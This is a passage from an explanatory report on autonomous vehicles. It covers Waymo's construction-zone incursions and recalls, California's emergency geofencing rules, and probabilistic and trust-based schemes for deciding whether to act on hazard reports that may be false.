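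Six of the entries were clearly missed hazards, because the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs. The seven in May are less clear. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. If it gave too much priority to other hazards, a car could have entered the construction zone while avoiding one of them.

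The May pause came as a rider's video of a Waymo car in a Bay Area construction zone was circulating online. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo cited no specific incident but said it was working to "integrate recent technical learnings into our software". *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports another incident that month, in which a robotaxi carrying a couple sped through a construction zone with police in pursuit.

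On June 8, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, all capable of driving on freeways without a human. Waymo owns the cars and can change their software itself, so they didn't have to go to a garage. The update improved how the cars recognize construction zones and gave those zones more priority over other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone, and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo changed its operations for planned closures and gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one.

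Freeway driving began to resume on June 25, and all the affected cars had the new software by June 29. Holt (2026) reported the return in late July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. Cars also began driving into closed lanes again, and eight did so between October 1 and November 6, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

On November 5, three of Waymo's cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days after the update, three more cars entered lanes that a road crew had marked off with cones.

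### A police traffic break, and California's ban

On November 6 a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco encountered a hazard warning without cones. The California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, in which police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across every lane to hold back traffic while other crews remove debris or clear a crash. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused when first encountering a traffic break, but slowing down and staying behind the police car anyway.

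The Waymo tried to pass. Rivers reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder, and Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. A car that got past could have reached people working on a road they believed was clear of traffic.

On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo's from the state's freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers Waymo's permits for both commercial deployment and driverless testing. The DMV found "an imminent hazard to public safety due to recurring incursions" into construction zones with workers and equipment present. It said the Burlingame entry had happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to ABC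 News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

Waymo replied that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and no cars collided. It also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", Potter reports. The first point is fair but offers limited reassurance, because even a careful car that enters a closed lane relies on luck that no worker is in its way. The dates contradict the second point, because 18 of the 24 entries came in groups of three or more on a single day, if the Burlingame cars are among the eight that Waymo counted up to November 6.

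Such groups are to be expected, because cars that run the same software make the same mistakes. If a navigation service treats moving traffic as a sign that a road has reopened, as Waze does, several Waymos driving past the same signs could help remove a real closure from the map.

By November 17 Waymo had stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as in Los Angeles and the Bay Area. Rides on ordinary streets continued, and Waymo planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

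On November 20, Waymo announced two more recalls, filed the day before. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events of October and November. When Rivers reported on the recalls on November 30, Waymo had not finished a remedy for those events, and its only fix was still to keep the cars off freeways. California will let them return only after Waymo shows that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Potter reports that the DMV has given no timetable.

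### When the officer disappears from view

The other recall announced on November 20 concerns officers directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had finished updating the software on November 6.

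A car that loses sight of an officer has no new information about what the officer wants, so it should keep following the last signal until the officer changes it or the car has good evidence that the officer has gone. Likewise, a lane closed by a row of cones is still closed when a truck hides half of the row.

However, vehicles that obey hand signals more reliably are also easier for impostors to misdirect. Hogan asks what would happen if the person waving a robotaxi through a red light weren't a police officer. A uniform or a marked car helps show that the person is an officer, but the vehicle cannot verify the hand signal itself.

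As with the freeway closures, a repair may have fallen short with school buses. In November NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo cars that had passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed its software remedy. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but crash figures don't include the times a car ignores a warning and hits nothing.

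### Why reducing one error increases the other

Suppose a car meets 1,000 groups of cones, and 100 of them close the lane it is about to use. The other 900 were left behind or close a different lane. These figures are invented to illustrate how obeying false cones and missing real closures are connected.

The car's software sorts each group by how much it looks like a closure.

| What the cones mean | Clearly closed | Doubtful | Clearly open | Total |
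|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car's lane is closed | 70 | 25 | 5 | 100 |
| The car's lane is open | 20 | 100 | 780 | 900 |

If the car avoids the lane only when it clearly looks closed, it misses 30 real closures and makes 20 needless detours. If it also avoids the lane in doubtful cases, it misses 5 closures but makes 120 needless detours. Moving the cutoff reduces one error but increases the other, because the doubtful cases include both real closures and harmless cones, and the car can't tell them apart from the cones alone.

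A missed closure can kill a road worker, while a needless detour usually adds a few minutes to a trip, so it is generally better to obey doubtful cones. How much better depends on the harm from each error, which changes with speed. A robotaxi that stops for a stray cone on a city street mostly annoys people, but one that stops abruptly in a freeway lane may be hit from behind. Designers therefore have a reason to make a car less willing to stop on a freeway, where driving through a closure is also most dangerous.

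Slowing down early avoids some of this conflict. The June update made a car slow down when it might already be in a construction zone, but slowing works better before the cones, while the car can still change lanes or take an exit.

### Evidence that reduces both errors

To reduce both errors at once, the car needs information that the cones don't provide. Suppose it also has the road agency's list of planned closures. The list includes 80% of the real closures in each group, but it also wrongly includes 10% of the open lanes, perhaps because nobody updated it when work finished early.

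| When the car avoids the lane | Closures missed | Needless detours |
|---|---|---|
| Only if it looks clearly closed | 30 | 20 |
| If it looks clearly closed or doubtful | 5 | 120 |
| If it looks clearly closed or doubtful, and is on the list | 24 | 12 |
| If it looks clearly closed, or looks doubtful and is on the list | 10 | 30 |

The third rule is a poor choice, even though it makes fewer errors of both kinds than the first, because it ignores 14 obvious closures that aren't on the list. A crew that has just closed a lane around a crash won't have announced it in advance. The fourth rule is safer because it uses the list to settle doubtful cases but never to overrule an obvious closure. It misses a third as many closures as the first rule but causes ten more detours.

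Advance closure data would have been especially useful for preventing the Phoenix entries, because the agency had planned those construction zones. A car that knows a ramp is closed can choose another before it reaches the sign. But the entries continued even though Waymo made changes after April to improve its cars' awareness of closures, and more operational changes in June for planned ones. The later closures may have been missing from Waymo's data, the data may have been wrong about which lanes were closed, or the cars may have used the data poorly. Advance closure data also can't warn a car about a traffic break that police started a minute ago.

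To judge whether cones mark a real closure, the car needs a second cue at the scene. Workers, a parked truck with a flashing arrow or a police car with its lights on make a real closure more likely. A cone that a protester used to stop a car usually has none of these around it. But their absence is weaker evidence than their presence, because crews often put out cones before the work starts and may leave them overnight. In a traffic break, the police cars are the warning, and a car that waits for cones or a sign will miss it.

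Remote staff can judge scenes that confuse the software, and they may recognise a prank faster than a car can. But if an employee takes ten seconds to look at the video and answer, a car at 65 miles per hour travels about 290 metres in that time. The car should therefore ask while it is still slowing down, and have a safe course of action if no answer comes. A large fleet that asked about every stray cone could also build up a backlog of requests, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut.

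A car that detects its mistake can help the rest of the fleet avoid it. If the first car to enter a closure on May 18 had reported that it was among workers or behind a line of cones, Waymo could have steered later cars away. This doesn't work when every car makes the same error without detecting it, and people at the scene are then the best source of information. Officials in California can now order driverless cars out of an area, and the order doesn't depend on the cars detecting cones correctly.

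## California's emergency avoidance messages

Section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code (California, 2024) lets officials send an avoidance order to a company that runs driverless cars, and the company must then redirect its fleet. The section took effect on July 1, 2026. The California DMV adopted matching rules on April 28, 2026. Its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers companies that are still testing, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers commercial service.

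### What an official can order

The law calls the order an "emergency geofencing message" (a geofence is a boundary drawn on a digital map). The message must identify a location by street address, intersection, coordinates or other customary means, direct vehicles to leave or avoid the area, and give an initial duration. The reason must be an emergency, defined as a sudden, unexpected event that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential services. A burst gas main would qualify, but planned roadworks would not.

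Emergency response officials include dispatchers, peace officers and first responders, and the DMV counts police, fire and emergency medical staff as first responders. The list is open-ended, and the statute doesn't require an official to get a supervisor's approval. The law covers companies whose vehicles, including heavy trucks, run with no human operator inside, but the DMV's certification for avoidance orders applies only to vehicles under 10,001 pounds.

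### Two minutes to redirect a fleet

A company has two minutes after receiving an order to "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area". The deadline applies to the company's instruction, not to the cars' departure, so a car stuck in traffic inside the area might take much longer to leave. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour covers about 0.8 miles in two minutes, so one well outside the area when the order arrived could enter it before the company has to send the instruction.

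The DMV described the duty more strictly in its announcement of the rules, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The table compares that announcement with the statute, the DMV's first draft and the final rules.

| Text | What has to happen | How long the area stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Section 38751 | Company directs its fleet within two minutes | For the time the official sets, unless an official extends it |
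| DMV draft, April 2025 | Company directs its fleet within two minutes | Until the agency that sent the order clears it |
| DMV final rules | Company directs its fleet within two minutes | For the time the official sets, unless an official extends it |
| DMV announcement, April 2026 | Cars inside must leave and no others may enter | For the duration of the incident |

Because the final rules are binding and the announcement is not, a company could meet the two-minute deadline while one of its cars was still parked beside a fire engine. The DMV might, however, penalise the company under other rules for the car's behaviour.

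The DMV can penalize a company by restricting, suspending or revoking its permit. Restrictions can reduce a fleet's size, area or hours, or require a human in each car. Suspension or revocation normally requires written notice of 15 days for testing and 30 days for commercial service. If the DMV finds an imminent hazard, it can act immediately, as it did on November 11, 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to the announcement, the response to a breach depends on the circumstances. It is unclear how the DMV would treat a company that delayed obeying a genuine order while it checked the sender, or one that cleared a district because of a false order.

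### The 30-second telephone line

Companies must also run a free telephone line for officials whenever a driverless car is on a public road. A remote employee who knows where the vehicles are and what they are doing must answer within 30 seconds. Cars under 10,001 pounds need a voice device that connects officials at the scene to such an employee within 30 seconds. The employee must be able to stop the car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it.

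San Francisco's transport agency told the DMV in December 2025 that Zoox had installed its voice device before the deadline and that the city's emergency staff had used it (SFMTA, 2025). The agency objected that companies only had to certify that they met the 30-second standard. It wanted monthly figures on how many calls each company answered within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes.

Figures from ordinary months would still be a poor guide to a disaster, when many agencies might call at once. During San Francisco's power cut in 2025, requests from Waymo's own cars were enough to create a backlog. Axios expects companies will have to either improve their technology for emergency scenes or employ more remote staff to handle them.

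### Why orders expire by themselves

The original definition from California DMV (2025) would have kept cars out of an avoidance area until the agency that sent the order allowed travel to resume. San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments opposed this in a joint letter. SFMTA (2025) argued that clearing every order would take up dispatchers' and first responders' time. It added that some emergencies close a road for days, while in others traffic can return before the last crew has left.

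The California DMV replaced its draft wording with the statute's because it agreed with commenters that the draft was inconsistent with the law, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

The change also limits the damage from a false order. Under the draft, a false order would have lasted until the agency it appeared to come from cleared it, and that agency might not have known it existed. A false order now lapses when its stated time runs out, but so does a genuine one if nobody extends it. If a fire chief closes a street for two hours and the fire burns for five, robotaxis could return while firefighters' hoses are still across the road.

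Section 38751 sets no maximum size or duration for an avoidance area. It also has no procedure for cancelling an order early, although an official could presumably do so by phone.

### Confirming who sent the order

Neither section 38751 nor the DMV's provisions on avoidance orders require a company to confirm who sent a message. Officials may use any "commonly available communication methods", so a small fire department doesn't have to buy special equipment.

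The texts provide for a form of enrolment. Once an official notifies a company that they want to start sending orders, the company has 30 business days (about six weeks) to give the official all the information needed for orders to be sent, received and answered. The company could use that time to confirm who employs the official and agree on how it will recognise later orders, which would get the slowest part of the check done before an emergency. But the law doesn't require this.

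Enrolment doesn't cover every genuine sender. Any emergency response official may issue an order, and the two-minute duty applies whether or not the sender is enrolled. A fire crew from a distant county helping with a wildfire could send a valid order to a company it has never dealt with. If the company accepted only enrolled senders, it would miss a real hazard.

The duty applies only to messages from an emergency response official, so a message from an impostor creates no obligation. This could later help a company defend its decision to ignore one, but its staff must decide within two minutes, and the law gives them no extra time to check.

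The DMV's cybersecurity rules may also apply. To offer commercial service, a company must certify that its vehicles meet current industry standards for defending against cyber-attacks, intrusions and "false vehicle control commands". Avoidance orders go to the company instead of a vehicle, so it is unclear whether that phrase covers them. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicles don't pose an unreasonable risk. The safety case must address cybersecurity, which the DMV defines to include communications and remote assistance. A company could explain there how it verifies avoidance orders, although the rules don't specifically require this.

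Some commenters raised the risk of misuse for a different tool, the override system that lets police and firefighters at the scene stop or move some autonomous vehicles. According to the California DMV's statement of reasons, they warned that publishing instructions for the system could lead to misuse. The DMV kept the requirement to publish instructions, but only for vehicles that have such a system.

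Those instructions belong in a First Responder Interaction Plan, which every company must publish. The plan must also include the emergency telephone number and explain how to approach the car, cut its power and tow it. The DMV's list of required contents doesn't mention avoidance orders. Companies give officials information about these orders during enrolment, so the public may be unable to see how a particular company checks them.

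### What a check costs, and what a mistake costs

San Francisco's December comments describe the harm that a fast order could prevent. Firefighters reached an overturned car with injured people inside near a freeway on-ramp and found as many as five or six autonomous vehicles stopped close by. The crew couldn't tell from outside whether the vehicles would stay still, so it had to set up barriers to protect itself and the patients. The city has also waited up to 90 minutes for company staff to come and deal with stopped vehicles.

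Suppose that three robotaxis a minute enter a district, and 40 are already there when an order arrives. Checking the order for 30 seconds lets in one or two more cars. If the company skips the check and the order is false, the 40 cars must leave, and the company turns away about 360 more over two hours. Counting cars alone strongly favors the check, but one extra robotaxi at a fire can block an ambulance, while most of the 360 would only take a detour or leave a passenger waiting longer.

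Whether a company should check an order before obeying it depends on the size of the area. For a single block, the company can sensibly obey first and confirm with the agency while its cars are leaving, because a false order would do little harm and the company could soon reverse its response. A short check before acting is more worthwhile when an order covers a whole city, because a mistake would strand many passengers at once, and hundreds of cars changing course together could cause congestion.

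Confirming that a message came from an official would not catch the official's own mistakes. If a dispatcher gives the wrong intersection for a fire, the company's cars avoid a clear street and keep driving towards the fire. An employee could catch this in a few seconds by reading the location back to the dispatcher. The employee could also check video from nearby cars. Smoke or flashing lights would support the order, but an empty street would not disprove it, because a gas leak is invisible and an evacuation may begin before the danger arrives.

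These checks need a person to handle the order. The law requires a person to answer the telephone line, but it doesn't require officials to send orders by telephone or an employee to review orders that arrive another way. The DMV's announcement calls the orders "electronic" directives. Software could pass an order to the fleet within seconds, but it would also pass on one with an implausible location unless the company had programmed a check for it.

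### The Emergency Alert System

American broadcasters have a similar problem with the Emergency Alert System, which interrupts radio and television programmes with official warnings. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the broadcasters' part of the system, explains in *Modernization of the Nation’s Alerting Systems* (2026) that thousands of federal, state, tribal and local authorities can send alerts, which reach stations in two ways.

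In the older method, stations listen to one another. An alert begins with coded audio tones that give the type of emergency, the area and the expiry time. If the area matches a station's settings, its equipment retransmits the alert, and other stations pick it up. The FCC calls this a "daisy chain". In the newer method, stations receive alerts over the internet from a system run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency. These alerts can include exact coordinates, whereas the older codes can only narrow the area to part of a county.

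In 2022, after what it called "troubling security incidents", the FCC proposed requiring broadcasters to report any compromise of their alerting equipment. Broadcasters and mobile carriers would have had to certify each year that they had a cybersecurity plan, with measures such as changing default passwords and installing updates promptly. Carriers would also have had to make sure that phones displayed only valid alerts.

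On June 25, 2026, the FCC ended that proposal and adopted narrower rules against particular kinds of attack on the Emergency Alert System. It wanted to preserve public trust in the system and protect it from hijacking by criminals and foreign adversaries. In the same document, it proposed that every alert be authenticated before transmission and asked for comments. Authentication was still only a proposal for this nationwide system, so its absence from California's new law is not unusual.

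The FCC also wants alerts to be fast, and it has sometimes accepted less precise targeting for speed. Mobile carriers must normally deliver an alert to the whole target area and no more than a tenth of a mile beyond it. At the request of the US Geological Survey, FCC staff waived the most precise targeting requirement for earthquake early warnings, presumably because those warnings are useful only in the few seconds before the shaking arrives.

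DAS (2026), a maker of alerting equipment, told the FCC in September that it generally supported the commission's efforts. It discussed requiring valid digital signatures on internet-format alerts and using a separate "role-based" framework to authenticate the older broadcast alerts. The separation makes sense because an internet message can easily carry a signature, while the older alerts pass from station to station as sound.

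As with V2X messages, a signature would prove who sent an alert, but not that the danger was real. Stations that rejected every alert without a valid signature could also block true ones, such as a flood warning from a county whose certificate had expired the night before. A company that accepted only signed avoidance orders would face the same risk, and would need a person on the telephone line who could confirm an order when the signature failed.

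## How a vehicle should weigh a report

A company that receives an avoidance order in California has to obey it, but it has no such duty to act on an ordinary hazard report. When a report of a crash beyond the next bend comes from a stranger's phone or another car's radio, the vehicle has to estimate how likely the crash is and choose a response that suits that probability.

### How likely the hazard is

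Bayes' rule, which updates the cells of an occupancy grid, also works for reports:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of receiving the report if the hazard is there, divided by the chance of receiving it if the road is clear.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a car meets a crash on one in every 1,000 trips along a road. If there is a crash, the car receives a report of it with probability 0.4. If there is none, it receives a false report with probability 0.002. The likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.002, or 200, so one report raises the odds from 1:999 to 200:999, a probability of about 17%.

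That figure is low because crashes are even rarer than false reports. Over a million trips, the car encounters 1,000 crashes and receives 400 true reports. On the other 999,000 trips it receives about 2,000 false ones, so about five in six reports are false. On an icy night when one trip in 100 encounters a crash, the same report would have a 67% chance of being true. The car should therefore base its starting odds of a crash on the road, the weather and the hour.

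The Iowa study's figure of 43% for Waze's coverage is a rough estimate of the chance that a real hazard gets reported, but official logs are too incomplete to estimate the chance of a report when there is no hazard. The likelihood ratio also depends on who is reporting. In Hao and Duan's cheap-talk model, a resident who reports a blocked street every day, whether or not it is blocked, has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the report leaves the odds unchanged.

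### When the second report copies the first

If a second, independent report arrives, the car multiplies the odds by 200 again, which makes them 40,000:999, or a probability of about 98%.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the second report just repeats the first. If the crash is real, the probability of a second report is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.46. If there is no crash, it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.002, or about 0.10. The second report then multiplies the odds of a crash by only 4.5, which makes the probability of a crash about 47%. Even a 1% chance of copying lowers that probability from 98% to 87%.

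Reports can be copied without anyone plotting to deceive. Google Maps repeats Waze's reports, cars relay one another's hazard messages, and a driver may brake only because the car in front did. A vehicle that can't tell where a report started should allow for some chance that it is a copy.

### Which response the probability justifies

Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real. Let *F* be the cost of responding to a hazard that isn't there, and *M* the extra cost of not responding to one that is. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and not responding has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Responding is therefore the cheaper choice when

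*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose a detour adds three minutes and a crash would hold the car up for an hour. A needless detour wastes three minutes, so *F* is 3. If the crash is real, the detour saves 57 minutes, so *M* is 57. The threshold for rerouting is 3/(3 + 57), or 5%.

On a busy road, a vehicle might slow down once the probability of a hazard reaches 20%, which implies that missing a hazard is four times as bad as slowing for nothing. A 90% threshold for hard braking implies that a needless emergency stop is nine times as bad as waiting when the hazard is real.

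| Evidence | Probability of a crash | Reroute (5%) | Slow down (20%) | Brake hard (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.1% | No | No | No |
| One report | 17% | Yes | No | No |
| Two reports, 10% chance of copying | 47% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two independent reports | 98% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The threshold for hard braking is high partly because a car with its own sensors can often wait to detect the hazard itself. Suppose a report places a stopped truck 500 metres ahead on a straight road, and the car's sensors can detect it from 200 metres. At 65 miles per hour, the car can wait until it detects the truck and still stop with moderate braking. *M* is then close to zero, so even a very probable report doesn't justify an emergency stop.

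If a bend hides the truck until the car is 40 metres away, waiting to see it before slowing is dangerous. Even if the car braked hard as soon as the truck came into view, it would hit the truck at about 37 miles per hour. If the car had slowed to 50 miles per hour before the bend, it could stop in 36 metres. Driving the 500 metres at that speed adds about five seconds to the trip. Slowing early therefore also makes it less dangerous to wait before an emergency stop.

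Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) simulated this approach with a hazard behind a curve. *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System* (Hasan, Shakeri and Westphal, 2026) describes the system, in which an outside report puts the car into a "cautious state" and it slows down. Safety-critical actions still require confirmation from onboard sensors.

| Outside hazard data | Time to collision (s) | Average braking needed (m/s²) |
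|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Unreliable | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Reliable | 4.5 | 1.3 |

Even unreliable data gave the car more time and gentler braking. But neither measure includes the delay when a car slows for a hazard that isn't there, so the results cover only the benefits of using the data.

### One witness, or a warning outside a school

On an empty road at night, a second report may never come, and its absence is not evidence against the first. In the example, the probability that the hazard is real stays at 17%, just below the 20% needed for the car to slow down.

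However, the 20% threshold assumes traffic behind the vehicle. On an empty road, slowing for nothing delays the vehicle by a few seconds and endangers almost nobody. If that cuts *F* to a quarter of its value, the threshold falls to about 6%, and the single report is enough. The vehicle can therefore act on weaker evidence on quiet roads, where there are fewer witnesses.

The threshold is even lower for a warning of children in the road outside a school. If failing to slow for a real child is 1,000 times as bad as slowing for nothing, the threshold is about 0.1%. That equals the starting probability in the example, so the car should slow down near the school even before it receives a report. School speed limits work on the same principle. At 20 miles per hour the car can stop in about six metres, so it can usually check with its own sensors before braking hard.

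A low threshold also makes a false warning more likely to work. At a school, a false warning delays each car by a few seconds, which is acceptable. A liar would gain more from a report that sends many cars on a detour.

### A hundred cars and one detour

The 5% threshold for rerouting applies when only one car takes the detour. Robotaxis that run the same software may all respond to the same report at once. Suppose each additional car on the detour delays every car on it by six seconds. If 100 cars divert, the detour takes 12.9 minutes instead of three, and the threshold rises to 12.9/60, or about 22%. A report with a 17% chance of being true justifies diverting one car but not all 100.

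An operator could divert some of the 100 cars. At 17%, a car that stays on its route can expect a ten-minute delay. Diverting about 35 cars would minimise the total expected delay. If each car decided for itself, about 71 would divert, at which point the detour would be as slow as the expected hold-up.

A few cars left on the route, driving slowly enough to stop, can also check the report, so the operator would soon know whether to bring the others back. The operator shouldn't leave any there if the report is of a fire or a gas leak, where even one car could get in the way.

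### RTEAM, which counts the cars behind

*Towards Smart Trust Evaluation in VANETs* (Atwah, 2022), a doctoral thesis at the University of Ottawa, presents RTEAM, a scheme for vehicles that receive conflicting reports in a VANET, a network of vehicles linked by radio. RTEAM's decision rule is the same comparison of losses.

RTEAM first discards reports that have expired, don't affect the vehicle's route, or come from untrusted senders, then weighs the rest. A report counts for more if its sender has a good record, was close to the event and reported promptly. Government vehicles have a role score of 0.9, and other vehicles have 0.5. Reports from vehicles involved in the event count most, followed by those from direct observers and then those from vehicles farther away. RTEAM uses the share of the total weight that supports the event as its probability.

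In Atwah's worked example, a car hears from ten others about a crash 50 seconds ahead. Four report the crash, including the two vehicles involved in it, and six deny it. Under a majority vote, the car would conclude that the road is clear. RTEAM calculates a 92% probability of a crash, well above the 41% threshold that its costs imply, so the car accepts the report and warns the six cars behind it.

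The costs depend on the number of following vehicles, *N*, and the time to the event in minutes, *T*. One of the thesis's three settings, meant for motorways and busy city streets, uses

*F* = 25 + (*N*/*T*)^1.2 and *M* = 15 + (*N*/*T*)^1.5

With six vehicles behind, these formulas imply the following thresholds.

| Time to the reported event | Probability needed to believe it |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 62% |
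| 1 minute | 53% |
| 20 seconds | 38% |
| 5 seconds | 24% |

RTEAM requires less evidence as the car gets closer to the reported event. This suits a human driver who can't yet see the crash and has little time left, but it suits an autonomous vehicle less well, because its own sensors may soon settle the question and a sudden stop becomes more dangerous as less time remains. RTEAM also treats every response as one action, though it assumes that drivers will brake harder when the event is near. Atwah had no real accident data for estimating the costs and assumed the shape of the curves, so the falling threshold is a design choice rather than a finding.

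In simulations of 100 vehicles on a three-lane motorway, 5% to 50% of the vehicles falsely reported that a crash had not happened. When 5% did so, the RTEAM scheme recognised the crash about 88% of the time, compared with less than 80% for two rival schemes. When 50% did so, RTEAM recognised it about 19% of the time, and the rivals about 10%.

Every simulated run contained a crash, so the tests couldn't reveal false alarms. A car that believed every crash report would have scored perfectly. RTEAM also needs at least two conflicting reports, so it can't help a car that has only one report. Atwah suggests that such a car could ask a roadside unit whether the event is on its list.

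### Waiting for more evidence

Two of the rival schemes sometimes failed to reach a decision, which Atwah called unacceptable. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) takes the opposite view with CREST, which lets a car put off deciding while its evidence is weak.

CREST gives each report a weight between 0 and 1 by multiplying the sender's trust value by scores for how close the sender was and how recent the report is. The trust values come from an updated version of IPEK. CREST then combines the reports with Yager's rule, which counts contradictions as uncertainty, and subtracts the support for "no hazard" from the support for "hazard". If the difference is at least 0.10 in either direction, the car decides. Otherwise it checks again every second as it drives from 325 to 250 metres from the event, which takes less than six seconds at 30 miles per hour.

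If the car is still unsure at the end, it can keep going, act on its best guess, or take the detour to be safe. The table compares these three policies with a version that decides as soon as it has one report.

| Policy | Hazards missed per 1,000 approaches | Needless detours per 1,000 approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 100.1 | 94.8 |
| Wait, then keep going | 136.9 | 65.9 |
| Wait, then act on the best guess | 96.1 | 81.0 |
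| Wait, then take the detour | 84.5 | 123.2 |

Waiting before guessing reduced both missed hazards and needless detours. The cautious policy missed 11.6 fewer hazards than the best guess but made 42.2 more needless detours, so it is the better choice if a missed hazard is more than about 3.6 times as bad as a needless detour. In the crash example, a missed hazard is 19 times as bad, which clearly favors caution.

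The advantage of waiting was smaller in heavy traffic, where cars had more reports. Cars ended up unsure in 5.4% of approaches with 150 vehicles on the simulated streets, and in 1.8% with 300. As in IPEK's tests, no message was lost and nobody used several identities.

The threshold of 0.10 is also low. A fresh report from a new sender 125 metres away has a weight of 0.25, which is enough for a car to accept it if no other sender contradicts it. Abasıkeleş-Turgut suggests raising the threshold at critical locations, but the study didn't test this. Outside a school, a car would then take longer to accept a warning, so the change would be safe only if cars slowed down in the meantime.

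A car can't wait indefinitely. Shahariar and Phillips note that a delay of 30 to 45 seconds can take a vehicle past the only junction that offers a detour. At 65 miles per hour, it would travel between 870 and 1,300 metres in that time. But deciding earlier can lead to more errors, because fewer reports have arrived. When CREST let cars decide about 170 metres before the event area instead of about 60, their share of wrong decisions rose from 4.4% to 6.5%.

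### A liar who adapts

The likelihood ratio of 200 came from past reports, but false reports may become more common if somebody learns that one report can divert a fleet. Suppose the chance of a false report on a clear road rises tenfold, to 0.02. The ratio falls to 20, and one report gives a hazard probability of 2%. A car still using the old ratio would calculate 17% and take the detour. A car using the new ratio would stay on its route, even if the report were true.

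A designer could choose a lower ratio in advance for places where someone could gain from a false report. With a ratio of 20, two independent reports put the probability of a real hazard at 29% and three put it at 89%, so diverting a fleet would take more than one liar. However, the system will miss some hazards that only one person reported.

Averages are also misleading when liars choose when to lie. Cavorsi and colleagues assume that all malicious robots lie with the same fixed probability and don't cooperate, which doesn't fit a liar who waits for the right moment.

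CREST's tests included attackers who knew the trust score that would get them revoked and lied only while they were safely above it. With 25% attackers who also falsified feedback, the F1 score for detecting them, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.95 to 0.56. The share of wrong decisions about events hardly changed, because these attackers had to be honest most of the time to protect their scores. That result is reassuring about ordinary traffic but less so about a criminal who needs only one lie to work, because one wrong decision barely changes an average.

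CREST does prevent a single report from moving the margin by more than its weight, so reversing a correct decision takes false reports with a combined weight of at least 0.20. But if the correct decision only just passed the 0.10 threshold, one fresh false report that appears to come from the scene could reverse it, even if the sender has a trust value of 0.20.

### Passing a doubtful message upwards

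In *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, Medam (2026) proposes passing a doubtful message to a system with a wider view instead of dropping it. The concern is that a filter strict enough to stop false braking warnings will also stop some true ones.

North American cars send ten status messages a second, or one every 100 milliseconds. Medam uses that interval as the time limit for checking a message. Software in the car has less than 10 milliseconds to verify the signature and compare the message with the car's own radar, lidar and cameras. It then accepts the message, drops it, holds it, or passes it to a roadside unit. When the checks are inconclusive, it tends to pass the message to the roadside unit.

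The roadside unit has 10 to 50 milliseconds to compare a message with what other vehicles in the area have observed. If the message reports an urgent danger but looks suspicious, the unit accepts it only if at least one independent vehicle supports it. Otherwise the unit drops the message and warns the car. A cloud service improves the detection software over minutes or hours, but it takes no part in individual decisions because the round trip could take up to 200 milliseconds.

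The two checks together take at most about 60 milliseconds, during which a car at 65 miles per hour travels 1.7 metres. They are worth that delay even before an emergency stop. The 100-millisecond limit comes from the timing of the messages, not from how long a car can safely wait, so a car with enough distance ahead could compare several messages before braking.

The support rule drops true warnings from lone witnesses, such as the one car that can see a child between parked vans. A better rule would drop a warning only if a vehicle with a clear view contradicted it, and would otherwise tell the receiving car to slow down. The unit would also need protection against Sybil attacks.

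Where there is no roadside unit, the car holds the doubtful message, assumes a safe default and compares its information with that of nearby cars. Medam reports no simulation or trial, so the system's accuracy is unknown. The proposal also raises a legal question, because no automotive cybersecurity standard determines when software may discard a safety message without a person's approval. Medam suggests that early versions might have to pass on doubtful messages and let people decide whether to discard them, which would be far too slow for a braking warning.

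### Sensors, probabilities or rank

The DLR system reflects the common view that outside reports should make a vehicle more careful but its own sensors should decide. The reasoning is that sending a false message from a distance is much easier than deceiving a car's lidar, and that the car will soon be able to check the report with its own sensors. On an older web page, Waymo wrote that it designed the computers that control its cars' movements to be isolated from their wireless connections, and that the cars don't need a constant connection to drive safely. This isolation protects against hackers but doesn't stop an operator from using outside information to choose a route.

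Sensors also make mistakes. Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes marked with cones. A car that requires its sensors to confirm every hazard will miss any hazard they can't recognise. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Europe's Path to Connected Cooperative and Automated Mobility* (2022) similarly suggests that outside information could help a car tell whether a yellow disc is a traffic light or the sun.

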